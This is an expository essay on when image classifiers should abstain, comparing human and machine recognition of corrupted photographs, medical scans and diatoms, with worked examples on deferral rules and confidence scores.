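Small changes to an image can also determine whether people recognise it. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) searched for minimal images by cropping a photograph or lowering its resolution in small steps until more than half of the people they asked could no longer name the object. A piece of a photograph counts as a minimal image if most people recognise it but most fail on each of its five slightly reduced versions.

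Recognition drops sharply when a minimal image is slightly reduced. In one pair that Ullman shows in slides for *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, 93% of people recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised the reduced version. In another pair, the share fell from 79% to zero. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) reports an average drop of 71 percentage points.

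Because of such drops, the strength of a corruption is a poor guide to whether people can recognise an image. Two crops of one VisAlign photograph could look almost identical, yet most people might name the animal in one and abstain on the other. Lee and colleagues give a related reason for surveying people about every uncertain image, which is that no general rule would work because visibility depends on the object, the type of corruption and the particular photograph.

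What people can recognise also depends on viewing time and practice. A 2020 study by Benoni, Harari and Ullman, listed as follow-up work on the Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* page, found that recognition of minimal images keeps developing for up to seconds of viewing. CIFAR-10H participants spent about four and a half seconds on each image, judging by their average completion time. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people matched labels to eight images that looked like television static and improved noticeably from the first trial to the last.

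### When the task needs an expert

Lee and colleagues could survey almost anyone because they chose ten mammals that most people know. Few people, however, could judge the collagen fibres in Schmarje and colleagues' collection. When a layperson abstains on such an image, it shows only that they lack training, because the image may still contain everything a specialist needs. For these tasks, the relevant humans are people who have learned the classes.

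The annotators' expertise varies across the collection. Citizen scientists labelled the plankton, radiologists took part in the tests of scan quality, and paid workers who knew the subject well graded the pigs' tails. The tails and the scans have two of the three lowest agreement figures in the table, despite their annotators' knowledge. One likely reason is that injury and image quality are matters of degree, so even experts have to decide where one class ends and the next begins.

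Expert answers are also scarce. Schmarje and colleagues note that many research projects struggle to have specialists label thousands of images even once. The scan-quality set has about 100 answers per image but only 310 images, and when the answers for an image split evenly, the margin of error is still about ten percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 400 expert answers for each closely divided scan.

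## Whether images people cannot read still show their class

When most people can no longer recognise the animal in a corrupted photograph, VisAlign counts abstaining as the best response, even though the file began as a clear picture of, say, a zebra. Lee and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix. Part of the defence concerns which mistakes do the most harm, a matter for the next section. The rest is a factual argument about what the image still contains:

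1. Corruption gradually removes the features that identify the object.
2. Once people no longer recognise the object, those features are gone.
3. A classifier that still names a class is therefore relying on noise.

Lee and colleagues imply step 2 without stating it outright. They ask for new labels that mark each corrupted image as either unrecognisable or containing essential features, as though no image could be both.

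Step 1 is sound because enough blur, noise or darkness turns any photograph into a uniform or random field, from which no classifier can identify the original object. But the features a classifier uses could disappear well after people stop recognising the object, or at different points for different corruptions.

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues consider the possibility that a machine sees better than people do. In their example, an elephant stands in a dark room, one person in a hundred can tell what it is, and the machine is 95% confident. Turning up the light would show whether the machine was right, but they argue that a single still image allows no such check. That is true of a photograph taken at night, but when researchers darken a photograph themselves, they can check the machine's answer against the original, and they can do this for thousands of images.

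### A photograph that only looks black

An ordinary greyscale photograph stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Dividing every value by 20 and dropping the remainder leaves only the 13 values from 0 to 12. A white stripe on a zebra might go from 230 to 11 and a dark stripe from 30 to 1. Both look black on a screen, so a person asked to name the animal would abstain.

Multiplying by 20 brings the stripes back at 220 and 20. Up to 20 neighbouring shades have merged into one, so the soft shading of the coat is lost, but the stripes and the outline remain, and most people would recognise the zebra at once. In this case the failure came from the limits of the eye and the screen, and anyone with photo-editing software could have corrected it.

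Dividing by 256 instead turns every pixel into 0. Every photograph then produces the same file, so the file contains no information about which animal was photographed.

People would abstain on both files because both look black, but step 2 is true only of the second. A photograph taken in a dark room falls somewhere between them, because the camera's sensor adds random noise and rescaling amplifies that noise along with the picture.

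An image file may retain information that a classifier cannot extract. For example, a network trained only on well-lit photographs may do no better than a person on the image whose pixel values were divided by 20, until someone rescales those values or trains the network on dark images.

### People and models on distorted photographs

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 58 models on photographs from 16 everyday classes, such as bird, boat and chair. It applied six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, chosen to be rare even in the huge collections of web images used to train current models. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The last column gives the highest score among the 18 models the paper lists individually.

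| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of brightened and darkened squares | 53% | 63% | 99% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Overlaid patches of other photographs ("stickers") | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Mosaic of other photographs | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitches") | 71% | 79% | 78% |

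Like the darkened zebra, the checkerboard changes brightness and leaves most of the detail in the file. The gap between people and the best model is wide.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the distortions leave by further training one large network on more than 336,000 photographs distorted in the same ways. On images with the strongest vertical lines, where people had outperformed every model, the network's accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. On the strongest mosaics, it rose from 15% to 48%. A network cannot beat guessing without some evidence of the class, so its accuracy on new photographs sets a minimum for the information left in them. The low scores before the extra training therefore reflected the network's limits as much as any loss of information.

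That evidence may come from the background instead of the object. The heaviest stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models succeed by using the little background still visible. The object's own features may therefore be nearly gone, as stated in step 2, while the image still contains clues to its class.

The study does not isolate images that nobody can read. It reports averages, and it required people to answer quickly, whereas VisAlign would have let them abstain. A student who clicked the wrong icon after 2.5 seconds might have recognised the object with more time to look.

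Newer models do not consistently rank above or below people. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) made pictures of fogged mirrors with a clear patch that someone seems to have wiped in the shape of an object, such as a guitar. An unrelated scene shows through the patch, so the outline suggests one thing and the colours another. With ten options per picture, people chose correctly 69.9% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 51.6% and Google's gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%. Seven standard image networks, given the same kind of ten-way choice, scored between 4% and 30%.

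Nobody recognised the object in 31 of the 500 pictures. But each picture received only about five answers, and if 30% of the public can read a picture, five people will all miss it about one time in six. The averages also don't show whether Gemini's additional correct answers were for those 31 pictures.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that people are typically still more accurate than models on an established set of tests with more ordinary image distortions, although models now lead on some distortions. People in those tests saw each image for a fifth of a second.

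How well a network classifies blurred images depends heavily on how it was trained. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one whose training images mimicked the way human eyesight develops. As blur increased, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the other network's roughly followed people's. The images therefore still contained usable features after the ordinary network had begun to fail.

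Current models also fail when blur is strong enough. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 25 openly available models on five levels of blur and of occlusion, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing. Step 2 would predict this for badly blurred images, though a model can also fall to guessing while information remains in the image, as the vertical lines showed.

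### Traits that experts do not read from scans

Specialists do not recognise some classes in medical scans, even when the image is perfect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. On chest X-rays, the networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the measure of separation that Zhang and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5.

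The team then degraded the X-rays. One filter removed the broad areas of light and dark and kept only fine texture. Networks trained and tested on these images still performed well long after the last recognisable structure had gone, when the radiologists on the team could not even tell that the images were X-rays. The opposite filter, which removed fine detail, lowered performance only when the images were visibly very degraded. The networks still did slightly better than guessing on X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

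Added noise reduced the score to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. According to the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the team added noise and blur only to the test images. Networks trained on noisy or blurred X-rays might have scored higher.

Gichoya and colleagues could not find what the networks were using. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, those from diagnoses alone scored at most 0.61, and those from age, sex, disease and build combined scored 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, barely changed the result, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

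In a similarly surprising result, Poplin and colleagues (2018) reported a score of 0.97 for telling a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. Eye doctors do not normally attempt this. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their score as 0.93, from a network trained on 175,825 photographs. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached only 0.80 on a mixed group of clinic patients. Their network also estimated age to within about six years on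 average.

Part of this signal is in features that people can measure, and they had failed to tell the sexes apart partly because they had not learned to look for those features. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work on young adults that combined known features, such as the paths of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (more oval in women) and the colour around the disc. A simple statistical model using these features scored about 0.78.

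Both lines of work refute step 2 as a general rule about human sight, since an image can show a class that no expert sees in it. They bear less directly on a blurred tiger, because people can recognise a tiger until the blur removes the features they rely on, whereas radiologists never had a way to recognise race in an X-ray. The filtered X-rays are closest to VisAlign's case, because people could not even tell that they were X-rays.

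### Confident answers without the object

Noise, by definition, carries no information about the class, so a classifier that relied on it would be right no more often than chance. Step 3 can therefore be true of a classifier that answers confidently and is often wrong, but not of one that keeps answering correctly on new images.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows that a network can confidently classify images that people find unrecognisable. One method of producing them, an evolutionary algorithm, makes random changes to a set of images, keeps the changes that raise the network's output for a chosen class, and repeats. Another, gradient ascent, calculates how to alter each pixel to raise that output. Some of the resulting images look like television static, yet the network labels them as a lion or some other familiar object with 99.99% confidence. High confidence therefore cannot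 by itself show that a corrupted photograph of a tiger still contains evidence of the tiger. However, because these images were optimised to raise the output, they reveal little about how often ordinary blur or darkness has the same effect.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took real photographs from CIFAR-10 and repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to a network's answer until only 5%, about 51 pixels, remained. One network correctly classified 95.2% of the whole images and 94.8% of the fragments. Four people who saw fragments of 100 images classified 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

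The network helped choose the pixels, so these figures are not decisive evidence that machines can see what people cannot. The selection procedure had the whole image available and kept the pixels that supported the network's existing answer. Other networks trained on whole images, including one of the same design as the original, classified only 26% to 29% of the same fragments correctly. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the original type of network's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

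Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on fragments alone. Those trained and tested on the selected pixels were right about 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the pixels reveal about the class, because the selection may give away which class the first network had chosen. Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on them were right on 51% of new images. So 51 random pixels contain information about the class, perhaps much of it in colours such as the blue behind an aeroplane. Carter and colleagues did not ask people to classify the random fragments.

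Vision-language models can answer questions about images correctly without receiving the images. *MIRAGE (2026)* reports that these models describe images they were never given, in terms indistinguishable from their descriptions of real ones, and that mentioning the test dataset's name raised their accuracy significantly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline (2026)* cites a finding that at least one leading model answered three quarters of a set of questions correctly without the images, using only patterns in the questions. A correct answer about a blacked-out photograph is therefore weak evidence that the model used information from it, unless the same model does worse when given a blank image with the same question.

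### A lasting signal or a regularity of one dataset

In most of these cases, the classifiers used patterns that correlated with the class, at least in the images that researchers tested, so "noise" is the wrong word for them. Users need to know whether the correlation will hold in other images.

Carter and colleagues found that one ImageNet network could identify a giant panda from pixels that included the bamboo around it. Bamboo is good evidence of a panda in a collection where most panda photographs contain it and few others do. It doesn't help identify a panda on a concrete floor, and it is misleading when a different animal stands among bamboo. They also mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists tend to include one when they already suspect cancer. A ruler would not be evidence of cancer in a clinic that measures every mole.

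To tell whether a classifier has learned a lasting signal or a regularity of one dataset, researchers can train it on images from one source and test it on images from others where the suspected regularity is absent or reversed. A second collection of web photographs may not be enough, because it might contain just as much bamboo, and a classifier that depended on bamboo would still pass. Researchers can also change the suspected cue directly, as VisAlign does when it places a zebra on the moon.

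Results vary from trait to trait:

- Gichoya and colleagues moved networks between three collections of chest X-rays. The score for identifying Black patients stayed between 0.955 and 0.983, which argues against a quirk of one hospital's equipment.
- The network of Korot and colleagues was right about a patient's sex on 86.5% of retinal photographs from its original source and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. Much of its signal carried over, but not all.
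- For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex held up across institutions and predictions of race did not. Race seemed to be a shortcut through other patient characteristics that varied with it in the training data.

A classifier that predicts a trait indirectly, through something correlated with it, can still work in a new place. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that predict traits such as blood pressure from retinal photographs. A network could do this partly by estimating the patient's age, since blood pressure tends to rise with age. Its predictions would then hold wherever age and blood pressure are related in the same way.

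None of these transfers used images degraded past recognition. Gichoya and colleagues used intact X-rays when they moved networks between hospitals, and ran their filter, noise and blur tests within a single collection. Their closest test to a combination of the two used re-digitised copies of X-rays, and performance dropped but stayed above guessing. Li and colleagues took both their training and test photographs from ImageNet, so backgrounds common to the two sets may explain part of the 90% scored by the network that learned to classify the vertical lines.

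To test step 2 directly, researchers would corrupt photographs from several sources, ask people to name the objects or abstain, and keep the images on which nearly everyone abstained. They would then train a classifier on these images from one source and measure its accuracy on those from the others, with blank images as a control. They would have to repeat the test for each corruption because accuracy can vary widely between them. Extra training took Li and colleagues' network to 90% accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines, but after the same training it was right on only about 14% of those with the heaviest stickers.

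## Whose failure should trigger abstention

If a classifier could reliably name the animal in photographs that no human can classify, Lee and colleagues' factual argument would fail for those photographs. Their recommendation to abstain might still be sound, because whether a classifier should answer also depends on how much harm its errors do, who would notice them, and what happens to an image after the classifier abstains.

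Researchers have defended four standards for when a classifier should abstain: when people would, when it is likely to be wrong, when the image is unlike its training data, and when a person would do better.

### People, the classifier and the training data

VisAlign uses the human standard. The main advantage of this standard is that people can supervise the classifier. If it answers only on images that people can classify, anyone who doubts an answer can check it by looking at the image. The standard also gives testers a fixed target, because the right action for an image is the same for every classifier.

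Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, favour failure detection, in which a classifier abstains on exactly the images it would get wrong. The images to refuse therefore depend on the classifier. A rule that refused all sketches, for example, would discard a robust network's correct answers, while one that accepted them all would let through a weaker network's mistakes. Chow's rule has the same aim, and Averly and Chao extend it to altered images and to classes the classifier has no label for.

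Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Averly and Chao found that no single scoring method was best at catching all three kinds of problem: errors on ordinary images, errors on altered images, and images of unlisted classes. Like Zhang and colleagues, *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that altered images make unlisted classes harder to detect.

This weakness is the best reason to abstain outside the training distribution. Engineers usually choose a threshold on images that resemble the training data, and a score of 0.95 may mean little on other kinds of images. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines out-of-distribution detection as detecting images to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) says that a change in appearance can leave a task without a sensible answer even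 when the list of classes stays the same, as with a photograph of a tiger that has turned completely black. The paper recommends discarding predictions on such images.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that a good model should generalise beyond its training data, so it should not refuse every altered image. It also found that simple statistics of an image's low-level features detect a change in appearance almost perfectly. A detector could therefore refuse images because they came from a different camera, even if the classifier classifies them well. When Yang and colleagues set detectors to refuse 75% of the images from unlisted classes, the detectors also refused a significant share of the altered photographs that the classifier had classified correctly.

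### Deferring to someone who would do better

None of these three standards accounts for who handles an image after the classifier abstains. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out that someone usually has to make the final decision, and that this person also makes mistakes. They propose learning to defer, in which the classifier hands over a case only when the next decision-maker is likely to do better.

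In their example, a model detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting the kind that lacks pigment. If it relied only on its uncertainty, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer. When the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass more cases to the doctor than its uncertainty alone would justify.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule. As in Chow's rule, an error costs 1 and answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. If the expert is right about this image with probability q and charges a fee c, deferring has an expected cost of 1 − q + c. The rule is therefore

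answer if p > q − c; otherwise defer.

If q and c are the same for every image, this is Chow's rule with a refusal cost of d = 1 − q + c. For example, an expert who has a 95% chance of being right on any image and charges 0.05 gives d = 0.1. The two rules differ when the expert is better on some images than on others.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, for "defer". On every training image, the training procedure pushes up the output for the true class. On images that the expert got right, it also pushes up the "defer" output. They prove that the ideal result is

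output for class k = (probability of class k) / (1 + q)

output for "defer" = q / (1 + q)

The largest class output and the "defer" output have the same denominator, so comparing them amounts to comparing p with q. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the outputs are about 0.32 and 0.47, so the network defers.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, simulating an expert by drawing one of the recorded human answers for each image. These answers were right 95.2% of the time. The network classified 51.7% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. It deferred the rest to the simulated expert, and their combined accuracy was 96.3%. These figures imply that the expert was right on about 93% of the deferred images, so those images were somewhat harder for people too.

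More recent work allows several experts. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), an expert may be a human or another model, each has its own fee, and some are unavailable for some images. All such systems need some record of how well the experts perform, whereas Chow's rule needs only a penalty for refusing.

### Where the standards disagree

The table shows what each standard would require for an image if we knew both whether people can name its class correctly and whether the classifier's answer is right.

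| Image | Abstain where people would | Abstain where the classifier errs | Abstain outside the training data | Abstain where a person would do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can classify it; classifier right | answer | answer | depends on the training data | answer |
| People can classify it; classifier wrong | answer | abstain | depends on the training data | defer |
| People cannot classify it; classifier right | abstain | answer | depends on the training data | answer |
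| People cannot classify it; classifier wrong | abstain | abstain | depends on the training data | no good option |

When people can classify an image, VisAlign requires a correct answer, even if the classifier cannot give one. But its scoring deducts c points for a wrong class and none for abstaining, so a classifier that would be wrong scores higher by abstaining whenever c is above zero. The conflict between abstaining when humans fail and abstaining when the classifier fails is therefore smaller than it looks.

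The main dispute is over images that people cannot classify but the classifier gets right, such as the chest X-rays from which networks predicted patients' race. On images that people cannot classify, Lee and colleagues give 1 point for abstaining and 0 points for a correct answer, because a correct answer does no harm. A wrong answer again loses c points. The classifier therefore scores best by always abstaining on these images, even if it would be right 999 times in 1,000.

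Mozannar and Sontag's system can only answer or ask the expert, so it has no good option when both the classifier and people would be wrong. A third action, such as taking another photograph, would help.

### An example with costs

In practice p and q are estimates, and the choice also depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose a wildlife park uses a classifier to log animals from its cameras. A wrong entry has a loss of 100, and discarding a picture has a loss of 20. Asking a ranger has a loss of 5, plus 100 if the ranger names the wrong animal. The classifier's training set contained only ordinary daytime photographs.

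| Picture | Classifier right | Ranger right | Cost of answering | Cost of discarding | Cost of asking the ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in daylight | 98% | 99% | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Zebra in snow | 60% | 98% | 40 | 20 | 7 |
| Very dark | 95% | 20% | 5 | 20 | 85 |
| Badly blurred | 40% | 30% | 60 | 20 | 75 |

For one picture of each kind, the expected costs are:

- 82 if the classifier answers where people can read the picture and discards the rest. Nearly half of this comes from answering on the zebra in snow.
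- 62 if it discards everything unlike its training data, which leaves only the clear picture.
- 47 if it discards pictures on which it is less than 80% likely to be right.
- 74 if it can only answer or ask the ranger, because it has to answer on the blurred picture.
- 34 if it can answer, discard or ask, and takes the cheapest action each time.

The human standard does badly here partly because it makes the classifier answer on a picture that is hard for it. A park could instead use the standard as an additional safeguard, so that the classifier answers only if people can read the picture and the classifier is at least 80% likely to be right. The total penalty is then 62, which is 15 more than with the 80% threshold alone. The whole difference comes from the dark picture, where the classifier now refuses, with a penalty of 20, instead of answering, with a penalty of 5.

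The safeguard's 15-unit loss assumes that the classifier is right on 95% of dark pictures. If it were right on only 70%, answering would lose an average of 30 units per picture, and the safeguard would reduce that loss by 10. The break-even accuracy is 80%, but it depends on the penalty for refusing. If discarding a picture carried a penalty of 70, the classifier should answer whenever it was more than 30% likely to be right, including on the blurred picture.

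### Safety first, superhuman ability later

Lee and colleagues' argument about harm concerns this uncertainty. If a classifier returns "elephant" for a picture that looks black, the person who receives the answer cannot check it by looking. Lee and colleagues write that VisAlign's main purpose is to test whether a model is safe. They suggest that once a model passes VisAlign, researchers should test any superhuman ability separately, in controlled experiments where someone can turn up the light. They compare this with drug development, in which early trials check for toxicity and side effects before later ones test whether the drug works.

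The argument is strongest for errors that begin after a system is in use. Suppose the park installs a new camera and the classifier's accuracy on every kind of picture falls to 60%. Rangers would soon notice wrong names on clear pictures but not on dark ones, where the penalty per answer would be 40 instead of 5 until someone happened to investigate. Refusing to answer on dark pictures keeps the penalty at 20, whatever the classifier's accuracy.

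The comparison with drugs is less convincing because early drug trials test for harm, whereas VisAlign's test on unreadable images measures departures from what people do. A correct answer on an unreadable image counts as a departure, even though Lee and colleagues accept that it has no negative impact.

A drug also stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas a classifier that passes VisAlign by refusing dark pictures has to start answering on them before anyone can use its superhuman ability. Once its threshold was changed or it was retrained, its VisAlign result would no longer describe how it behaves on those pictures. The later experiment would then have to establish safety as well as ability, by measuring how often the classifier is wrong on pictures that people cannot read.

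### Checking an answer by other means

Researchers can often measure that error rate, because the image is rarely the only evidence of its class. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, and a patient's later health can show whether a scan contained early signs of disease. The park could compare a dark picture with one from an infrared camera beside it. With enough such records, a classifier's owners can estimate how often it is right on unreadable images and use that estimate to choose a threshold.

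These checks usually come after someone has acted on the answer, so they protect later patients better than the current one. They can also be biased, because doctors mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious or that a classifier has flagged. The records would therefore contain few of the cancers that both the doctor and the classifier missed. Following up a random sample of the patients whom the classifier called healthy would reveal some of those cancers, but few doctors would biopsy skin that looks healthy for this purpose.

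The case for deferring also depends on what the next decision-maker knows beyond the image. Madras and colleagues assume that this person has information the model lacks, as when a doctor can run further tests. The relevant q is then the chance that the doctor is right after those tests, which may be high even if nobody can read the image. The park ranger had only the picture, so forwarding a dark one was pointless. A standard based only on whether humans can classify the image treats these two cases the same.

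### Refused scans in Thai clinics

Refusals can do harm too, as shown by a Google system that screened eyes for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

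Before the system arrived, nurses photographed the retina and sent the image to an eye specialist, who was often far away. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically took another one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually got a reply within days. An automatic result within minutes would have been a large improvement.

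MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020 that the system gave no result for more than a fifth of images. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed no disease.

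The rejection rule was closest to the standard of abstaining outside the training data. It was apparently stricter than the human standard, since nurses thought they could read some of the rejected scans. They may have been wrong, since Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in their ability to assess the images, and that most felt able to detect the disease but not to grade its severity. A system designed to defer might have sent the rejected scans to the remote specialist, as the clinics had done before, and asked for a second trip only from patients whose scans the specialist could not read either.

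A refusal can turn into a missed case. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, the system rejects 200 scans, and 20 of those 200 patients have disease that needs treatment. If a quarter of the 20 never make the second trip, five cases go untreated, and none of them raises the system's selective risk. Answering on all 200 scans would miss fewer cases only if the classifier detected more than 15 of the 20, and it would also raise some false alarms.

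Regulators can overlook this kind of harm. MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* notes that American and European approval rules for medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better patient outcomes.

### Diatoms for the expert

In other fields, a refusal takes little more than an expert's time to resolve. Diatoms are microscopic algae, and biologists judge the health of rivers by which species live there. Identifying the species takes specialists, whose numbers are falling. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work a classifier could take over. It used 35,447 microscope images of 759 kinds of diatom, many with fewer than ten images each.

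The diatom classifier identified a diatom's species when its confidence score reached 0.934 and otherwise marked the image for an expert. Without abstention, its macro-F1 was 90.35%. This metric scores each species for both missed and false identifications, then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. With the threshold, macro-F1 rose to 99.01% on the 66.2% of images it classified.

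That would save experts about two-thirds of their work, but the classifier would already have named most of the remaining images correctly. It was right on 95% of the 7,090 test images, which leaves about 355 errors, and it abstained on about 2,400. Even if all its errors were among the images it abstained on, it had named at least 85% of those images correctly. N'gadi and colleagues consider this caution desirable because one mistake about a rare species could distort the assessment of a river.

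The experiment was a simulation on stored images, and no expert re-examined the images that the classifier abstained on. So it shows where the classifier was uncertain, but not whether an expert would have done better, as the deferral standard requires. An expert probably would have done better on rare species. The classifier abstained on every test image of at least three species that each made up less than 0.3% of its training data, and a specialist may know such species well from other sources.

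The advantage is less clear for other images. N'gadi and colleagues note that even experienced specialists can see few distinguishing features in diatoms that are small or seen from the side, and that experts can disagree about the same specimen, especially if it is damaged. To find out which images are worth sending, they would need several experts to independently identify a sample of the passed-on diatoms. They would also need a better source for the correct names, such as DNA from the same specimen, than one expert's earlier label.

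## Confidence scores computed from a trained classifier

The diatom classifier refused every image whose confidence score fell below 0.934. With a different score, it would have refused different images. Engineers can compute many scores for a classifier that was not trained to abstain. Some use only the classifier's outputs, some use the network's internal features, and others compare the predictions of several networks.

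Three images from earlier show what each score can detect. A mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous. A donkey is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on VisAlign's ten mammals. A photograph darkened until it looks black is unreadable, at least to people.

### The largest output and the entropy

The simplest score is the largest softmax output, also called the maximum softmax probability:

score = largest of p_1, …, p_n

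A confidence score should detect the mark halfway between a 4 and a 9, because a network trained on many such marks, some labelled 4 and some 9, learns to output about 0.5 for each digit. It can easily miss the donkey, whose body resembles a zebra's but not those of the other nine mammals. It detects the black photograph only if the network's outputs are nearly even across the classes. As with the plain white image, that may depend on how balanced the training set was.

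Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain one reason for the misses. The network ViT-B/16 computes its outputs directly from 768 numbers, called features, that describe the image. The confidence score is the largest output, a single number, so around any given image only one direction of change in the features affects it much, and changes in the other 767 directions barely affect it. Two images can therefore both score 0.95 even if only one has features typical of its class.

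Entropy is computed from all the outputs, and the classifier abstains when it is high. Entropy often ranks images differently from the largest output. For example, a ten-class network might give one image 0.5 for each of two classes, and a second image 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine. The largest output is lower for the first image, so a classifier using that score would abstain on the first image before the second. The normalised entropy is 0.30 for the first image and 0.73 for the second, so a classifier using entropy would abstain on the second image first. If the outputs were true probabilities, Chow's rule would give the same order as the largest output, since the classifier would be wrong 50% of the time on the first image and 45% on the second. Entropy is better suited to images that don't resemble any particular class.

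Test results are mixed on whether entropy or the largest output is better at finding errors. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names. On photographs of pets, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 89% of the time with entropy and 77% with a variant of the largest output. On textures, the figures were 79% and 78%. Shin and Kim found the reverse on ViT-B/16, with 80% for a generalised form of entropy and 85% for the largest output.

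### A tie that does not trigger abstention

Entropy can also serve as an output in its own right. To give their classifiers an eleventh output, Lee and colleagues treated the entropy of the ten class outputs as the probability of abstaining, then rescaled the ten so that all eleven added up to 1. With entropy normalised as before, this means

output for "abstain" = a = entropy / log 10

new output for class k = (1 − a) · p_k

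For a 50/50 tie, the entropy is log 2 (0.693). Dividing by log 10 (2.303) gives 0.30 for "abstain". The two classes split the remaining 0.70 equally, at 0.35 each. A classifier that returns the largest of its eleven outputs therefore picks one of the tied classes, although it has no basis for choosing between them.

| Original ten outputs | "Abstain" | Each leading class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
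| one class at 1 | 0 | 1 | answer |
| two classes at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | answer |
| three classes at 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.17 | abstain |
| ten classes at 0.1 | 1 | 0 | abstain |

The flat output in the last row always triggers abstention, so the conversion works for an image that could belong to any class but fails for one that could belong to either of two classes.

The "abstain" output also depends on how many classes the task lists, even when the image is equally ambiguous. In a two-way tie, "abstain" would be the largest output if there were fewer than eight classes, but with 1,000 classes it would get only 0.10 and each tied class would keep 0.45.

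Lowering the entropy threshold only partly solves the problem. A classifier that abstained whenever the normalised entropy exceeded 0.2 would abstain on the tie, but it would also abstain on an image with 0.9 for one class and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine, which has a normalised entropy of 0.24. If it instead abstained whenever the largest output was below 0.6, it would abstain on the tie and classify the other image.

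### Temperature and a nudge to the pixels

ODIN, a method for detecting out-of-distribution images, changes the largest softmax output in two ways. It first divides every raw score by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_n / T)]

A temperature above 1 makes the outputs more even. ODIN then calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the largest output, and moves every pixel a tiny step ε in that direction:

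x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log p_top(x; T))

The score is the largest output for the altered image x′. The step tends to raise the output more for images like the training data than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The adversarial noise in VisAlign's Category 3 does the opposite, pushing the network towards a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested a variant inspired by ODIN, but they describe its step as lowering the softmax score, so their results may not apply to ODIN itself.

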